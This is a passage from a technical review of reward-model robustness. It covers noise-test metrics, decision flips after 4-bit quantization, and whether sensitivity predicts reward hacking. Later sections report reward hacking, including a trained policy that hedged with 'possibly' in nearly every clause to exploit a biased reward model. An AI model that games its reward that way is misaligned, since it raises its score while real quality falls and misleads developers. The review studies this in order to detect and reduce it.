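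Xu and colleagues describe the effect of deleting the question as minor. In the Qwen columns the loss is 0.4 and 0.2 points, which could easily be chance. But a reward model can only affect the gain from selection, so the loss should be compared with that gain. For the Llama model with the outcome reward model, selection gained 10.4 points, and deleting the question removed 3.0 of them, or 29 percent. With the process reward model, it removed 23 percent of the gain.

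A rank correlation measures how much the ranking changed, but not whether it should have changed. A correct solution to one problem is usually a wrong answer to another, so a good reward model should rank solutions differently when the question changes. A model whose scores did not depend on the question would be faulty, yet its rank correlation would be perfect.

### Reward Auditor

An observed change may be systematic or may come from the choice of test pairs. Zang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Auditor*, use a statistical test to tell the two apart. For each pair, they calculate the model's predicted probability that people prefer the chosen response, sigmoid(m), and subtract the same probability after a change to the text. If Δ is this drop in confidence, their effect size is

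mean(Δ) / SD(Δ),

a paired version of Cohen's d.

The significance test reverses the sign of each drop Δ at random and repeats this B times. If the change in the text does no systematic harm, positive and negative drops are equally likely, and the observed result should look like the randomized ones. The p-value is (c + 1)/(B + 1), where c is the number of randomized results at least as large as the observed one. Unlike an ordinary t-test, this method doesn't assume that the drops are Gaussian, and for most of the models tested they often were not.

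Zang and colleagues changed the inputs in ten ways. Five add emphasis marks, extra spaces around punctuation, a random username, a random web link or typing errors to the prompt. The other five rewrite the responses by substituting synonyms, lengthening the text, formatting it in Markdown, translating it, or doing the last three together.

Ten independent tests at the 5 percent level have a 40 percent chance of producing at least one false alarm. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false alarms among the significant results. It sorts L p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th value is at most αk/L, and treats the first k results as significant. Zang and colleagues divide each threshold by an estimate of the probability that the change has no effect, which makes the test less strict for a group of changes that mostly do harm.

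The paper tested 26 models on the chat questions of RM-Bench, including ordinary reward models and language models prompted to act as judges. Translation significantly lowered confidence in 22 models and synonyms did so in 20, but extra spaces did so in only three and emphasis marks in two. The significant effect sizes for translation ranged from 0.14 to 0.74. The paper counts 21 models that fail on both prompt changes and response changes, but its results table marks significant drops for both types of change in only 15 models, and for at least one type in 22.

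The effect size depends on the scale of the scores but not on their offset. If a margin falls from 2 to 1, the predicted probability drops from 0.88 to 0.73. If all scores are five times as large, the margin falls from 10 to 5 and the probability drops by less than 0.01. Dividing by SD(Δ) doesn't correct this, because the margins don't all shrink in the same proportion.

The effect size is also poor at detecting random noise. Noise that raises the confidence in half of the pairs and lowers it in the other half gives a mean change close to zero, even if it flips the preference in many pairs. A tiny drop that is nearly the same in every pair, however, gives a large effect size. The measure suits rewrites that push scores in one direction, but a flip rate is better for Gaussian noise.

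Zang and colleagues also tested whether the effect sizes predict how well a reward model works in training. They chose five reward models with low risk scores and five with high scores. With each, they trained two policies using PPO, one on clean text and one on text with the same kinds of changes, and GPT-5 compared the two policies' answers. The Spearman correlation between a reward model's risk and the win rate of the policy trained on changed text was −0.881. The change in the reward model's accuracy correlated only weakly with the win rate (−0.261), and that correlation was not significant (p = 0.47).

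This is good evidence that confidence can carry information that accuracy misses. But the correlation of −0.881 probably overstates the strength of the relationship, because the ten models came from the two ends of the range and the training text contained the same changes that the risk score measures.

### Where these measures mislead

A stable reward model can be useless. For example, one that scored responses by length alone might hardly react to weight noise. A model that gives everything nearly the same score will also show little absolute change, because its scores span such a narrow range. When Tang and colleagues had Qwen2.5-VL-7B rate 240 videos from 1 to 5, the standard deviation of its scores was only 0.258. Giving it explicit criteria raised this to 0.471. A change of 0.1 would be 39 percent of the smaller spread but 21 percent of the larger one. The noise-to-spread ratio corrects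 for a narrow range, but no measure of stability shows whether the model ranks responses correctly, so the report of a noise test has to include accuracy on clean inputs.

The flip rate depends on which pairs the experimenter chose, because pairs with small margins flip far more often. A benchmark of difficult pairs can make a reward model look much more fragile than a benchmark of easy ones. Reporting flips by margin addresses this problem. Shewale and colleagues did this for quantized reward models and found that between 88.9 and 100 percent of flips occurred where the margin was less than twice its noise.

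Comparing two reward models also requires the number of pairs in each group. If the flip formula holds, both models have nearly the same flip rate at a given z, and the less stable model has more pairs at low z. Some flips at low z matter little, because people may also have no preference between the two responses.

Offset-free measures cannot detect a common shift, so a developer who filters responses with a fixed threshold should also report how many accept-or-reject decisions change at that threshold. Dividing the common shift by the within-prompt spread gives a measure of its size that does not depend on scale.

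### A minimum report

A reader can interpret a noise test, and compare it with others, if the report contains at least the following:

- Accuracy on clean inputs and the within-prompt spread of the clean scores.
- Where the experimenter added the noise, the rule for setting its level, and results for at least three levels.
- The number of noise draws, their random seeds, and whether both responses in a pair shared a draw.
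- The noise-to-spread ratio and the flip rate within prompts, with flips grouped by margin and the number of pairs in each group.
- For best-of-n selection, the share of prompts whose top response changes. For a fixed threshold, the share of decisions that change.
- A 95 percent interval for each result. Pairs from the same prompt share responses and are not independent, so one should resample whole prompts, as Shewale and colleagues did 2,000 times. With weight noise, the interval must also reflect the variation between draws. If none of 300 independent pairs flips, the true flip rate could still be as high as 1 percent.

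## What 4-bit quantization does to reward models' decisions

Reward models have to score many responses, so developers often save memory by storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16. They then usually check that accuracy on a benchmark has hardly changed. *The Vulnerability Window* (Shewale et al.) compares individual decisions before and after quantization. In some cases, several percent of the decisions changed even though accuracy stayed the same.

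### How rounding to 4 bits works

The simplest method is round-to-nearest. In the version that Khan, L and Misri (2026), in *Bits or permutations?*, describe, the software splits the weights into groups of 64 and gives each group a step size,

step = (largest absolute weight in the group) / 7.

Quantization then replaces each weight with the nearest multiple of the step. Four bits can store 16 whole numbers, here −8 to 7, and each group's step takes another 16 bits. If the largest weight in a group is 0.07, the step is 0.01, so a weight of 0.0234 becomes 0.02 and a weight of 0.004 becomes 0.

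The rounding error is at most half a step in either direction. *Quantizing Recurrent Language Models Is Easier Than You Think* (2026) models it as uniform over that range, which gives a variance of step²/12 and, in this example, a standard deviation of about 0.003. Khan and colleagues measured the error for Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, and it works out to about 11 percent of a typical weight. That is roughly twice the 5 percent Gaussian noise that Li and colleagues added during fine-tuning.

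Shewale and colleagues tested round-to-nearest with groups of 128 weights (INT4-RTN) and three other quantizers. NF4 spaces its 16 levels unevenly to suit weights with a bell-shaped distribution, and FP4 uses 4-bit floating-point numbers. GPTQ runs sample texts through the network and chooses the rounded weights so that each layer's output changes little on those texts, even if some weights move further than they would with round-to-nearest.

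### Comparing rounding with Gaussian noise

Unlike Gaussian noise, rounding error has a hard limit and depends on the weights. Khan and colleagues found that 4-bit rounding set 16 percent of the weights to exactly zero. With GPTQ, the error also depends on the sample texts. Quantizing the same weights twice in the same way gives the same result, so an experimenter has only one disturbed network and can't average over repeated draws.

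When a margin adds up small effects from many weights, the sum is often close to Gaussian, so the shape of the individual errors matters less. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) uses Gaussian noise as an approximation for this reason. But two disturbances of the same size can still have very different effects. Khan and colleagues replaced the rounding error in each group of weights with Gaussian noise of equal size and tested the models on multiple-choice questions. Qwen3-1.7B answered 67.4 percent correctly at 16 bits, 61.8 percent after rounding and 50.0 percent with the noise. Qwen3-0.6B answered 35.1 percent correctly after rounding, which was between its scores of 38.6 and 33.4 percent with two draws of noise.

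The arrangement of quantization errors can matter as much as their size. Masud and Shefa (2026, *Audit at the Precision You Deploy*) trained a language model on number sequences written by another model instructed to prefer pandas. The trained model named the panda as its favourite animal about 55 percent of the time. One 4-bit quantizer, HQQ, raised this to between 61 and 67 percent, while NF4 lowered it to between 28 and 30, although their errors differed in size by only about 4 percent. When Masud and Shefa shuffled HQQ's errors within groups of 64 weights, the rate ranged from 25 to 77 percent. A preference learned from text about pandas barely changed under either quantizer. Reward models also learn from explicit preferences, so quantization may affect them less than the first experiment suggests. However, Masud and Shefa could not tell whether the difference came from the type of training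 or from how much it changed the weights.

These results do not fit easily with the linearity theorem in *Pushing the Limits of Large Language Model Quantization via the Linearity Theorem* (2024), which relates a language model's loss of quality to the squared size of the error in each layer. *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (2026) explains that the theorem assumes the network is equally sensitive to every direction of change within a layer. That assumption may be adequate for an average over a lot of text but still fail for a single preference.

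*How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Almeida Felicio, 2026) compared alterations to models by how much they changed the output. Across 802 altered copies of 19 language models, alterations that changed the predicted probabilities equally also changed the top choice of next token at nearly the same rate. The rates for methods including quantization, pruning and Gaussian weight noise agreed to within about 5.5 percent. So Gaussian noise can change about as many decisions as quantization does if it changes the outputs equally. Matching the size of the weight error doesn't guarantee equal changes in the outputs, and a developer still has to test the quantized model itself.

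### How flips cancel in the accuracy

Shewale and colleagues quantized eight reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, six from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family and two from the GRM family. They compared each quantized model with its 16-bit version on 2,985 pairs from RewardBench. Quantization flipped between 1.1 and 12.3 percent of decisions. The table shows some of the results. A harmful flip turns a right decision into a wrong one, and a helpful flip does the reverse.

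| Skywork model based on | Quantizer | Change in accuracy (points) | Harmful flips | Helpful flips | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | INT4-RTN | −4.96 | 258 | 110 | 12.3% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | NF4 | −2.08 | 133 | 71 | 6.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | GPTQ | −4.22 | 200 | 74 | 9.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | NF4 | −0.03 | 60 | 59 | 4.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | INT4-RTN | −0.34 | 50 | 40 | 3.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | NF4 | −0.20 | 21 | 15 | 1.2% |

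For Llama-3.2-1B with NF4, accuracy fell from 88.41 to 88.38 percent, a net loss of one pair, although 119 decisions had changed. The published figures give these counts:

| | Right after quantization | Wrong after quantization | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right at 16 bits | 2,579 | 60 | 2,639 |
| Wrong at 16 bits | 59 | 287 | 346 |
| Total | 2,638 | 347 | 2,985 |

The 346 wrong decisions produced as many flips as the 2,639 right ones because each was about seven times as likely to flip (17 percent against 2.3). This is most likely because reward models tend to be wrong on pairs with small margins. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, had already found this pattern in language models that answer multiple-choice questions. When they quantized Llama2-70b to 4 bits, 5.0 percent of its right answers and 13.2 percent of its wrong ones changed, and the wrong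 answers had smaller margins on average. Across six quantization methods and seven tasks, accuracy changed by at most about 2 points, while up to 13.6 percent of answers switched between right and wrong.

In the reward models, harmful and helpful flips usually cancelled only partly. Harmful flips outnumbered helpful ones in all 24 Skywork settings, and the difference was statistically significant in 15 of them after correction for multiple tests. Accuracy therefore often fell, but the size of the drop gave little indication of how many decisions had changed.

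A calibrated quantizer can flip more decisions than an uncalibrated one. In Llama-3.2-1B, GPTQ flipped 9.2 percent of decisions and INT4-RTN flipped 7.0 percent, even though GPTQ's error in the layer outputs was about a third of INT4-RTN's on the layers that Shewale and colleagues checked. GPTQ is designed to preserve each layer's output and doesn't account for which comparisons are close.

The flip rates reached 12 to 13 percent on RewardBench pairs designed to mislead a judge, but stayed in the low single digits on easy conversations.

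### Testing the flip formula

Shewale and colleagues needed an estimate of s to test the flip formula, Φ(−|m|/s). Each quantizer produces only one disturbed network, so they measured s across pairs instead of across draws. They subtracted the 16-bit margin from the quantized margin for every even-numbered RewardBench pair and took the standard deviation of these differences. They then averaged the formula's flip probability over the odd-numbered pairs and compared it with the share of those pairs that flipped.

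| Skywork model based on | Quantizer | Predicted flip rate | Observed flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | INT4-RTN | 15.7% | 12.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | NF4 | 7.3% | 3.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | NF4 | 5.2% | 2.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | NF4 | 2.1% | 1.2% |

The prediction was too high in all 30 combinations of reward model and quantizer. In the published NF4 and INT4-RTN results, the excess ranged from 25 to about 150 percent. Shewale and colleagues do not explain why.

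Extreme errors probably account for some of the gap between predicted and observed flips. Almeida Felicio shows that, for small noise, the overall flip rate is proportional to the average absolute change in the margin. This average is 0.80·s for Gaussian noise, but it is smaller relative to s if a few very large errors inflate the standard deviation. The reward models' errors included more extreme values than Gaussian noise would. For a Laplace distribution, whose tails are about as heavy as those of some of the quantized models' errors, the average is 0.71·s, so the formula would predict 13 percent too many flips, which is well short of the observed gap.

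Differences in noise between pairs could explain more. Similar responses tend to have close scores, and those scores tend to move together when the weights change. The pairs with small margins, which account for nearly all the flips, may therefore have less noise than the benchmark-wide value of s suggests. Estimating s from those pairs alone would test this.

Shrinking margins don't seem to be the cause. INT4-RTN reduced the margins of the 0.6-billion-parameter model by about 38 percent. This shrinkage increases s but doesn't reverse any pair by itself. When Shewale and colleagues allowed for the shrinkage and for an average shift, the predicted number of harmful flips in a held-out test rose from 216 to 268, further from the 171 that occurred.

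*Quantizing Diffusion LLMs under Parallel Decoding* (2026) suggests that the Gaussian curve itself can work well. For two language models that fill in many words at once, the curve missed the observed flip rates by an average of 0.1 and 0.8 percentage points. This was an easier test because the paper chose the noise scale that best fitted the observed flips instead of measuring it from the scores, and fitting can compensate for errors that a measured scale would have. The quantization also affected activations, not only weights.

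The formula was less reliable for generative judges, which are language models that write "A" or "B" to choose between two responses. Shewale and colleagues defined the margin for these judges as the difference between the model's raw scores for the two letters, averaged over both orders of the responses. The formula again predicted too many flips in four of six settings, but it predicted slightly too few for Qwen2.5-7B with NF4 (4.3 percent predicted, 4.8 percent observed) and far too few for Qwen2.5-3B with INT4-RTN (23.6 percent predicted, 37.6 percent observed). The judges sometimes reversed decisions whose margins were three to five times s, which should almost never happen if the noise is Gaussian. The reason is unclear, but s ignores any average shift in the margins, and in a separate test NF4 had moved Qwen2.5-7B's average margin by 0.9·s.

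### Why small reward models flip more

*The Vulnerability Window* is named for the pairs whose margins are smaller than 2s. With NF4, these pairs made up 24.9 percent of comparisons for the 0.6-billion-parameter Skywork model and 7.0 percent for the 8-billion-parameter one, on RewardBench and a set of maths problems combined. The ratio of s to the standard deviation of the margins fell from 0.34 to 0.10, so the larger model's margins were more spread out relative to its noise. Dutta and colleagues also found that larger language models generally flipped less.

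However, counting flips in a sample predicts a quantized model's flip rate on other pairs from the same benchmark better than the formula does. Shewale and colleagues used 200 RewardBench pairs to predict the flip rate on the rest. The sample's flip rate was off by 0.99 percentage points on average, and the formula's prediction by 2.35. The formula was more accurate than counting when the predictions were for maths problems instead. With s from RewardBench and the 16-bit margins of the maths problems, it predicted their flip rate to within 0.59 points, whereas the RewardBench flip rate was off by 3.40. An ordinary logistic curve fitted to the margins had an error of 0.33, so the advantage came from knowing the margins rather than from the Gaussian formula.

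### Choosing the best of 64 answers

Shewale and colleagues then measured how quantization affected best-of-64 selection on 1,000 maths problems. Both versions of a reward model scored the same 64 answers to each problem. The table counts a changed selection only if each version had a single highest-scoring answer.

| Reward model and quantizer | Accuracy lost on RewardBench (points) | Flip rate on RewardBench | Problems with a changed selection | Problems with a changed final answer |
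|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM-gemma2-2B, NF4 | 0.60 | 3.0% | 14.6% | 2.6% |
| GRM-gemma2-2B, INT4-RTN | 0.84 | 5.0% | 22.1% | 4.2% |
| Skywork Llama-3.2-1B, NF4 | 0.03 | 4.0% | 34.5% | 4.5% |
| Skywork Llama-3.2-1B, GPTQ | 4.22 | 9.2% | 42.7% | 6.6% |
| Skywork Qwen3-0.6B, NF4 | 2.08 | 6.8% | 47.7% | 7.1% |
| Skywork Qwen3-0.6B, INT4-RTN | 4.96 | 12.3% | 65.7% | 9.6% |

Quantization changed selections much more often than RewardBench decisions. This is unsurprising because the best few of 64 answers often have nearly equal scores, and any of them can move into first place. Most replacements reached the same final answer by a different solution, and none of the six differences in the share of correct answers was statistically significant. These results are less reassuring for essays or conversations, where two responses have no single final answer to share.

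Across the six settings, changed selections correlated more strongly with the RewardBench flip rate (Spearman correlation of 0.89) than with the loss of accuracy (0.77). This difference comes from two NF4 settings, Llama-3.2-1B and GRM-gemma2-2B, because the two measures rank the settings identically except for swapping these two. Llama-3.2-1B lost the least accuracy, while GRM-gemma2-2B had the lowest flip rate and the fewest changed selections. Still, the accuracy figure was clearly misleading for Llama-3.2-1B, which lost 0.03 points but changed its selection on a third of the problems.

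Quantization had a clearer effect on correctness when the wrong answers were deliberately persuasive. On 1,260 problems, each with one correct answer and three persuasive wrong ones, INT4-RTN raised the smallest Skywork model's error rate from 5.9 to 10.5 percent. NF4 reduced errors in the two GRM models, correcting 41 wrong choices and making 13 correct ones wrong. These results do not support a general claim that 4-bit reward models are easier to fool.

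### How far the results generalize

Of the 30 settings in *The Vulnerability Window*, a recent preprint, 24 come from the Skywork family and all use the same benchmark, which limits their variety. The paper discloses that Claude, an AI model, drafted the text and wrote much of the analysis code under the authors' supervision. Shewale and colleagues have released the scores and scripts, so others can check the calculations.

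Its main findings agree with studies of other kinds of quantized model, including Dutta and colleagues'. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (2026) reports that language-model agents kept a steady overall score after quantization while errors accumulated in decisions with small margins. In *Quantizing Diffusion LLMs under Parallel Decoding*, about half of the choices with margins below 0.1 flipped, as expected when zero-mean noise affects near ties. None of these studies tested reward models, so they support the general pattern but not the specific flip rates.

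Some measured flips may come from the software instead of the rounded weights, as in the batch-size example. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026) measured this in two decision-making models. Quantizing them to 4 bits changed 139 and 136 decisions, while restarting the quantized models changed up to 20 and 22. The number of changes from restarting varied by model and number format, so each quantized reward model needs a repeat run with unchanged weights.

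## Whether sensitivity to noise predicts trouble in training

The quantization tests measured flip rates on a fixed set of responses. In training, the responses change because the policy moves towards whatever scores highest. Some responses score highly only because the reward model misjudges them, and a policy that learns to produce them can raise its score while quality stalls or falls. Researchers call this reward hacking.

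A noise test might predict reward hacking. If a tiny change to an image raises its score a lot, the reward model is probably wrong about that image or ones close to it, since the change can hardly have improved the image by that much. Training that follows the score's gradient is likely to find such errors. The hypothesis is that a reward model that reacts strongly to small disturbances should also be easy to hack.

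### Sharpness during one training run

Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, tested a version of this hypothesis on image generators. They compare reward hacking to an adversarial attack, in which an invisible change to an image makes a classifier give the wrong label. They expect a reward model to agree best with people where its score is locally flat, and they measure the opposite of flatness, sharpness, as

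S = average over images of [r(x) − min r(x + δ)],

where the minimum covers all changes δ shorter than ρ. Instead of searching for the minimum, they take one step of length ρ against the gradient g, which gives r(x) − r(x − ρg/‖g‖).

They then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator, to score highly on HPSv2, a reward model for images. During the run they tracked the sharpness of HPSv2 and estimated image quality with two other reward models, PickScore and ImageReward, in place of human judges. Sharpness had a correlation of −0.802 with PickScore and −0.669 with ImageReward, so images tended to score lower on both when HPSv2 was sharper around them.

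These correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because they come from a single training run. Any two quantities that drift steadily during training will correlate, whether or not one affects the other. If PickScore fell steadily, for example, the step count would predict it very well. Sharpness would be a useful warning sign if it predicted the decline better than the step count or the HPSv2 score, but Kim and Sim do not report that comparison. They also chose the one-step version of sharpness because it correlated best with the judges' scores, so the correlation may be weaker in a new run.

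The judges are themselves reward models and may share some of HPSv2's errors. Kim and Sim acknowledge that the method works only if the models' weaknesses differ.

Sharpness is also measured in the same units as the score. This doesn't matter within one run, but comparing S between two reward models can't show which is easier to hack unless each model's S is divided by its within-prompt spread in scores.

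S measures the effect of the worst change of a given length, whereas a noise test uses random changes. For small ρ, the worst change lowers the score by ρ‖g‖. A random change of the same length typically moves it by only ρ‖g‖/√d, where d is the number of values in the image. An image of 512 by 512 pixels in three colours has d = 786,432, so the worst change has nearly 900 times the effect. But both effects are proportional to ‖g‖, so a test with Gaussian noise would have produced the same two correlations as long as the score is roughly linear over these distances, though the two measures can give different results where the score curves.

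### Training on a flattened score

Kim and Sim's remedy, RSA-FT, trains the generator on the lowest score near each image instead of the score of the image itself. Each training step works as follows:

1. The generator makes an image from a prompt and random noise.
2. The trainer computes the gradient of the score with respect to the image and takes a step of length ρ against it. This step is the image perturbation.
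3. The trainer computes the gradient of the score with respect to the generator's weights and moves the weights a distance ρ_w against it.
4. The generator with the shifted weights makes the image again, the trainer adds the image perturbation, and the reward model scores the result.
5. The trainer uses the gradient of this score to update the original weights, treating both perturbations as constants.

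To first order, the perturbed image scores r(x) − ρ‖g‖. The perturbation therefore acts like a penalty on steep slopes and favours images that score highly in flat regions.

Step 3 shifts the generator's weights, which changes the image. It is therefore another way of perturbing the reward model's input, limited to images that a slightly different generator would make. RSA-FT never changes the reward model's own weights, so its results are not evidence about whether adding noise to those weights is a good way to test a reward model.

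The table shows an ablation in which Kim and Sim applied each perturbation separately to four existing methods for training on reward gradients. Each cell gives the HPSv2.1 score, then the PickScore. Before fine-tuning, Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored 23.57 and 20.55.

| Training method | No perturbation | Image only | Generator weights only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRaFT | 26.87 / 20.67 | 27.30 / 20.82 | 27.83 / 20.78 | 28.28 / 20.91 |
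| AlignProp | 25.12 / 20.35 | 30.98 / 21.22 | 31.56 / 21.43 | 32.02 / 21.53 |
| ReFL | 34.95 / 21.96 | 35.67 / 22.01 | 35.77 / 22.01 | 35.81 / 22.13 |
| DRTune | 34.93 / 21.91 | 35.09 / 21.83 | 34.81 / 21.83 | 35.57 / 21.92 |

Using both perturbations gave the best result for every method, although DRTune's PickScore rose by only 0.01. The paper describes each perturbation as helpful by itself, but either one alone lowered DRTune's PickScore. ImageReward rose in every case. The tables don't report the spread between repeated runs, so the smaller differences are hard to judge. Some results also differ between tables. For example, ImageReward for DRTune with both perturbations is 1.452 in one table and 0.903 in another.

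The improvement may not come from less reward hacking. HPSv2.1 also rose, whereas a method that stopped the generator from exploiting HPSv2 might be expected to raise PickScore while lowering HPSv2.1 or leaving it unchanged. The largest gain was for AlignProp, which without RSA-FT had hardly improved even the score it trained on. ReFL and DRTune reached about 35 on that score with no perturbation. RSA-FT may therefore have fixed a training run that was working badly, which would raise all three scores whether or not hacking had been a problem.

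The perturbation may also be too small to affect the gradient much. Kim and Sim tried 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 for both ρ and ρ_w and found 0.01 best. If ρ is the length of the whole image perturbation, as their formula states, each pixel value changes by about 0.00001. By comparison, one brightness step in an ordinary 8-bit image is about 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1. Such a small change can alter the gradient only if the slope of HPSv2 varies over very short distances, which is possible but not shown in the paper. Replacing the worst-case perturbation with a random one of the same length would have shown whether the direction matters. Kim and Sim mention Gaussian averaging as an alternative but did not pursue it.

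They also asked 17 people to compare images made with and without RSA-FT. They say the answers support the method, but that the study was too small for definite conclusions.

### Different scores for equally good responses

Sharpness concerns tiny changes to one image. Viswanathan and colleagues instead studied separate responses that are equally good, such as the two correct Wimbledon answers. They call a reward model oversensitive if it scores such responses differently, because a policy can exploit the difference.

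They measure this with two rates, both of which treat score differences up to a tolerance ε as ties. Discriminative ability is the share of pairs of unequal quality in which the better response scores higher by more than ε. Specificity is the share of equally good pairs whose scores differ by no more than ε. Ordinary benchmarks mostly measure discriminative ability, because they assume that one response in each pair is better.

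A simple model shows how a reward model can do well on one and badly on the other. Suppose that responses are either good or bad, that the average scores of the two groups differ by G, and that scores within each group have a Gaussian spread with standard deviation τ. The signal-to-noise ratio for the prompt is k = G/τ. With ε in units of G,

discriminative ability = Φ(k(1 − ε)/√2),

specificity = 2Φ(kε/√2) − 1.

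For k = 4 and ε = 0.1, the reward model separates good from bad 99.5 percent of the time, but it treats only 22 percent of equally good pairs as ties. Replacing scores below the midpoint of the two averages with 0 and scores above it with 1 gives about 95.5 percent on both measures.

Calculating k requires knowing which responses are equally good. Viswanathan and colleagues use k in proofs and do not measure it for any reward model. Despite its name, k has little to do with a noise test, because the "noise" is a fixed function of the response and would be the same if the reward model scored the response again. This noise can even make the result of a noise test look better, since spurious differences between equally good responses increase the within-prompt spread, which lowers the noise-to-spread ratio for the same disturbance.

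### Grouping scores with dropout

In practice nobody knows where the boundaries between quality levels lie, so Viswanathan and colleagues estimate them from the variation among each response's four dropout scores. They use this variation to calculate the probability that two responses' scores differ by less than a width Δ. An algorithm then groups the responses so that this probability is above a threshold p* for every pair in a group, and each response's new reward is the rank of its group.

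The width Δ is in the units of the score, so each reward model needs its own value. Viswanathan and colleagues used 13 handwritten prompts to choose the values, setting Δ to 10 for the two Skywork models, 5 for GRM and 0.08 for ArmoRM. If dropout barely changes the scores, the rule effectively groups responses whose scores lie within Δ of each other, and the measured noise hardly matters. Two results suggest this is the case. Changing the number of dropout samples from 3 to 12 made almost no difference, and simply averaging four dropout scores did not help. A comparison with fixed-width groups and no dropout would settle the question, but the baselines did not include one.

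On the "Ties" questions of RewardBench 2, which have several acceptable answers, the original scores of the four reward models had a discriminative ability of 93 to 99 percent and a specificity of 35 to 45 percent. Grouping raised specificity for all four. For GRM, specificity rose from 41 to 79 percent, but discriminative ability fell from 97 to 83 percent. GRM's accuracy on the benchmark's own measure, which requires every acceptable answer to score above every wrong one, fell from 83 to 35 percent. Grouping can remove many real distinctions along with the spurious ones.

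Viswanathan and colleagues built spurious differences into a reward model to see whether a policy would exploit them. Most of the reward model's training pairs contrasted a response that followed the instructions with one that did not. The other 10 or 20 percent contrasted two equally correct responses and favoured the one with more hedging words, such as "possibly". With 20 percent hedging pairs, a policy trained on the original scores first became more accurate, then less accurate as its hedging increased. It eventually put "possibly" into almost every clause of its answer to a riddle. The policy trained on grouped scores hedged less and kept its accuracy.

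They also trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO on the four published reward models. The table shows its accuracy on MATH, a set of maths problems, as the mean and standard deviation of three runs. The model scored 47.2 before training.

| Reward model | β = 0.01, original scores | β = 0.01, grouped | β = 0.05, original scores | β = 0.05, grouped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 48.0 ± 1.3 | 49.6 ± 0.5 | 51.9 ± 0.3 | 52.6 ± 0.4 |
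| Skywork V2 | 50.1 ± 1.6 | 47.8 ± 1.5 | 51.6 ± 0.8 | 33.4 ± 28.3 |
| GRM | 39.5 ± 0.9 | 45.9 ± 1.4 | 48.5 ± 0.3 | 49.0 ± 0.5 |
| ArmoRM | 19.1 ± 27.0 | 38.0 ± 2.3 | 20.8 ± 16.8 | 45.1 ± 1.5 |

The paper reports improvements of more than one standard deviation in 10 of 24 comparisons across three benchmarks and no significant losses, though the second claim depends on a lenient test. With Skywork V2 and β = 0.05, grouping lowered mean accuracy from 51.6 to 33.4, but one failed run made the standard deviation so large that the drop does not count as significant. The gains for ArmoRM are easier to believe, since training on its original scores went badly under both penalties.

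If oversensitivity predicts trouble, the reward models with the lowest specificity should produce the worst policies. With β = 0.01, Skywork V2 ranked highest on both specificity and the trained policy's accuracy on MATH, followed by Skywork V1, GRM and ArmoRM, as predicted. With β = 0.05, the two Skywork models swapped places in accuracy, and the order matched discriminative ability instead. Four reward models are too few to separate the two explanations, and none of these results shows whether a reward model that varies more under dropout trains a worse policy.

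### Adding noise to the score

Experiments with score noise test the algorithm that uses the scores, not the reward model.

Wei, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *ReDit*, found that such noise can even help. They trained language models with GRPO on rule-based rewards, which depended mostly on whether an answer was correct and followed the right format. If all the responses in a group get the same reward, GRPO gives them an advantage of zero, and the model learns nothing from them. Wei and colleagues added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of about 0.03 to each reward. After 9,000 training steps, accuracy on MATH was 52.6 percent with the noise and 48.0 percent without it. On GSM8K, a set of easier maths problems, accuracy was 90.8 percent with the noise and 89.1 percent without it. The paper reports that 1,000 steps with noise were about as good as 9,000 without.

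So little noise can have an effect because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose four correct responses all have a reward of 1, and the noise adds 0.02, −0.01, 0.03 and −0.04. Their advantages change from zero to 0.73, −0.37, 1.10 and −1.46, which are as large as those in a group with real differences. This pushes the policy in a random direction, which Wei and colleagues interpret as useful exploration. In a group with two correct and two wrong responses, the rewards have a standard deviation of 0.5, so the same noise typically changes each advantage by only about 0.06.

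Too much noise can hide the signal, and performance got worse when the standard deviation was about 0.29. When Wei and colleagues replaced the rules with a reward model that gave continuous scores between 0 and 1, adding noise did not visibly change the speed of learning or the final accuracy. They conclude that noise helps only with discrete rewards. This fits the example above, because continuous scores rarely tie.

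*Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* adds noise to scores that guide a fixed language model as it writes, so no training of that model takes place. The paper passes each score r through a sigmoid,

B · sigmoid(α(r − m)),

where B is the largest possible reward, α sets the steepness and m is a threshold for the prompt. It reports that this method is robust to noise in the reward. The sigmoid makes that plausible for scores far from the threshold. With α = 1 and B = 1, lowering a score that is 4 above the threshold by 1 reduces the reward by 0.03. The same change to a score exactly at the threshold reduces it by 0.23. An abrupt threshold would be worse still, because a tiny change could switch the reward between 0 and B. The paper gives this as a reason for using the smooth version.

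### Random errors and consistent errors

Training can tolerate large random errors in the score and still exploit a small error that is always the same. The policy gradient shows why. Let π(y) be the probability that the policy gives to response y, and let e be the error in its score. The policy then moves in the direction

E[(r + e) ∇log π(y)] = E[r ∇log π(y)] + E[e ∇log π(y)].

If e is a new random number each time, with mean zero and no relation to the response, the last term is zero. Wei and colleagues use this argument to show that their noise leaves the expected gradient unchanged. Their proof covers the plain policy gradient but not GRPO, which also divides by a noisy standard deviation. If the error is a fixed function b(y) of the response, the last term equals the gradient of the average error, and training increases the error in the same way as the real reward.

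Suppose two responses are equally good and equally likely before training, but the reward model always scores one of them 0.1 too high. With a KL penalty of β = 0.05, the optimal policy produces the overrated response e^(0.1/0.05), or about 7.4, times as often as the other. With β = 0.01, the factor is about 22,000. Random noise drawn separately for each sample, with a standard deviation of 1, is ten times as large as this error but favours neither response on average. Over N samples, the consistent error adds up to 0.1N, while the sum of the random errors typically grows only as √N. The two totals are equal after 100 samples, and after 10,000 the consistent error's total is ten times as large.

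With random noise, the policy still needs more samples to learn the same thing. In best-of-n selection, the developer chooses once from one set of scores, so the noise is not averaged out and a response can win because of a random error in its score.

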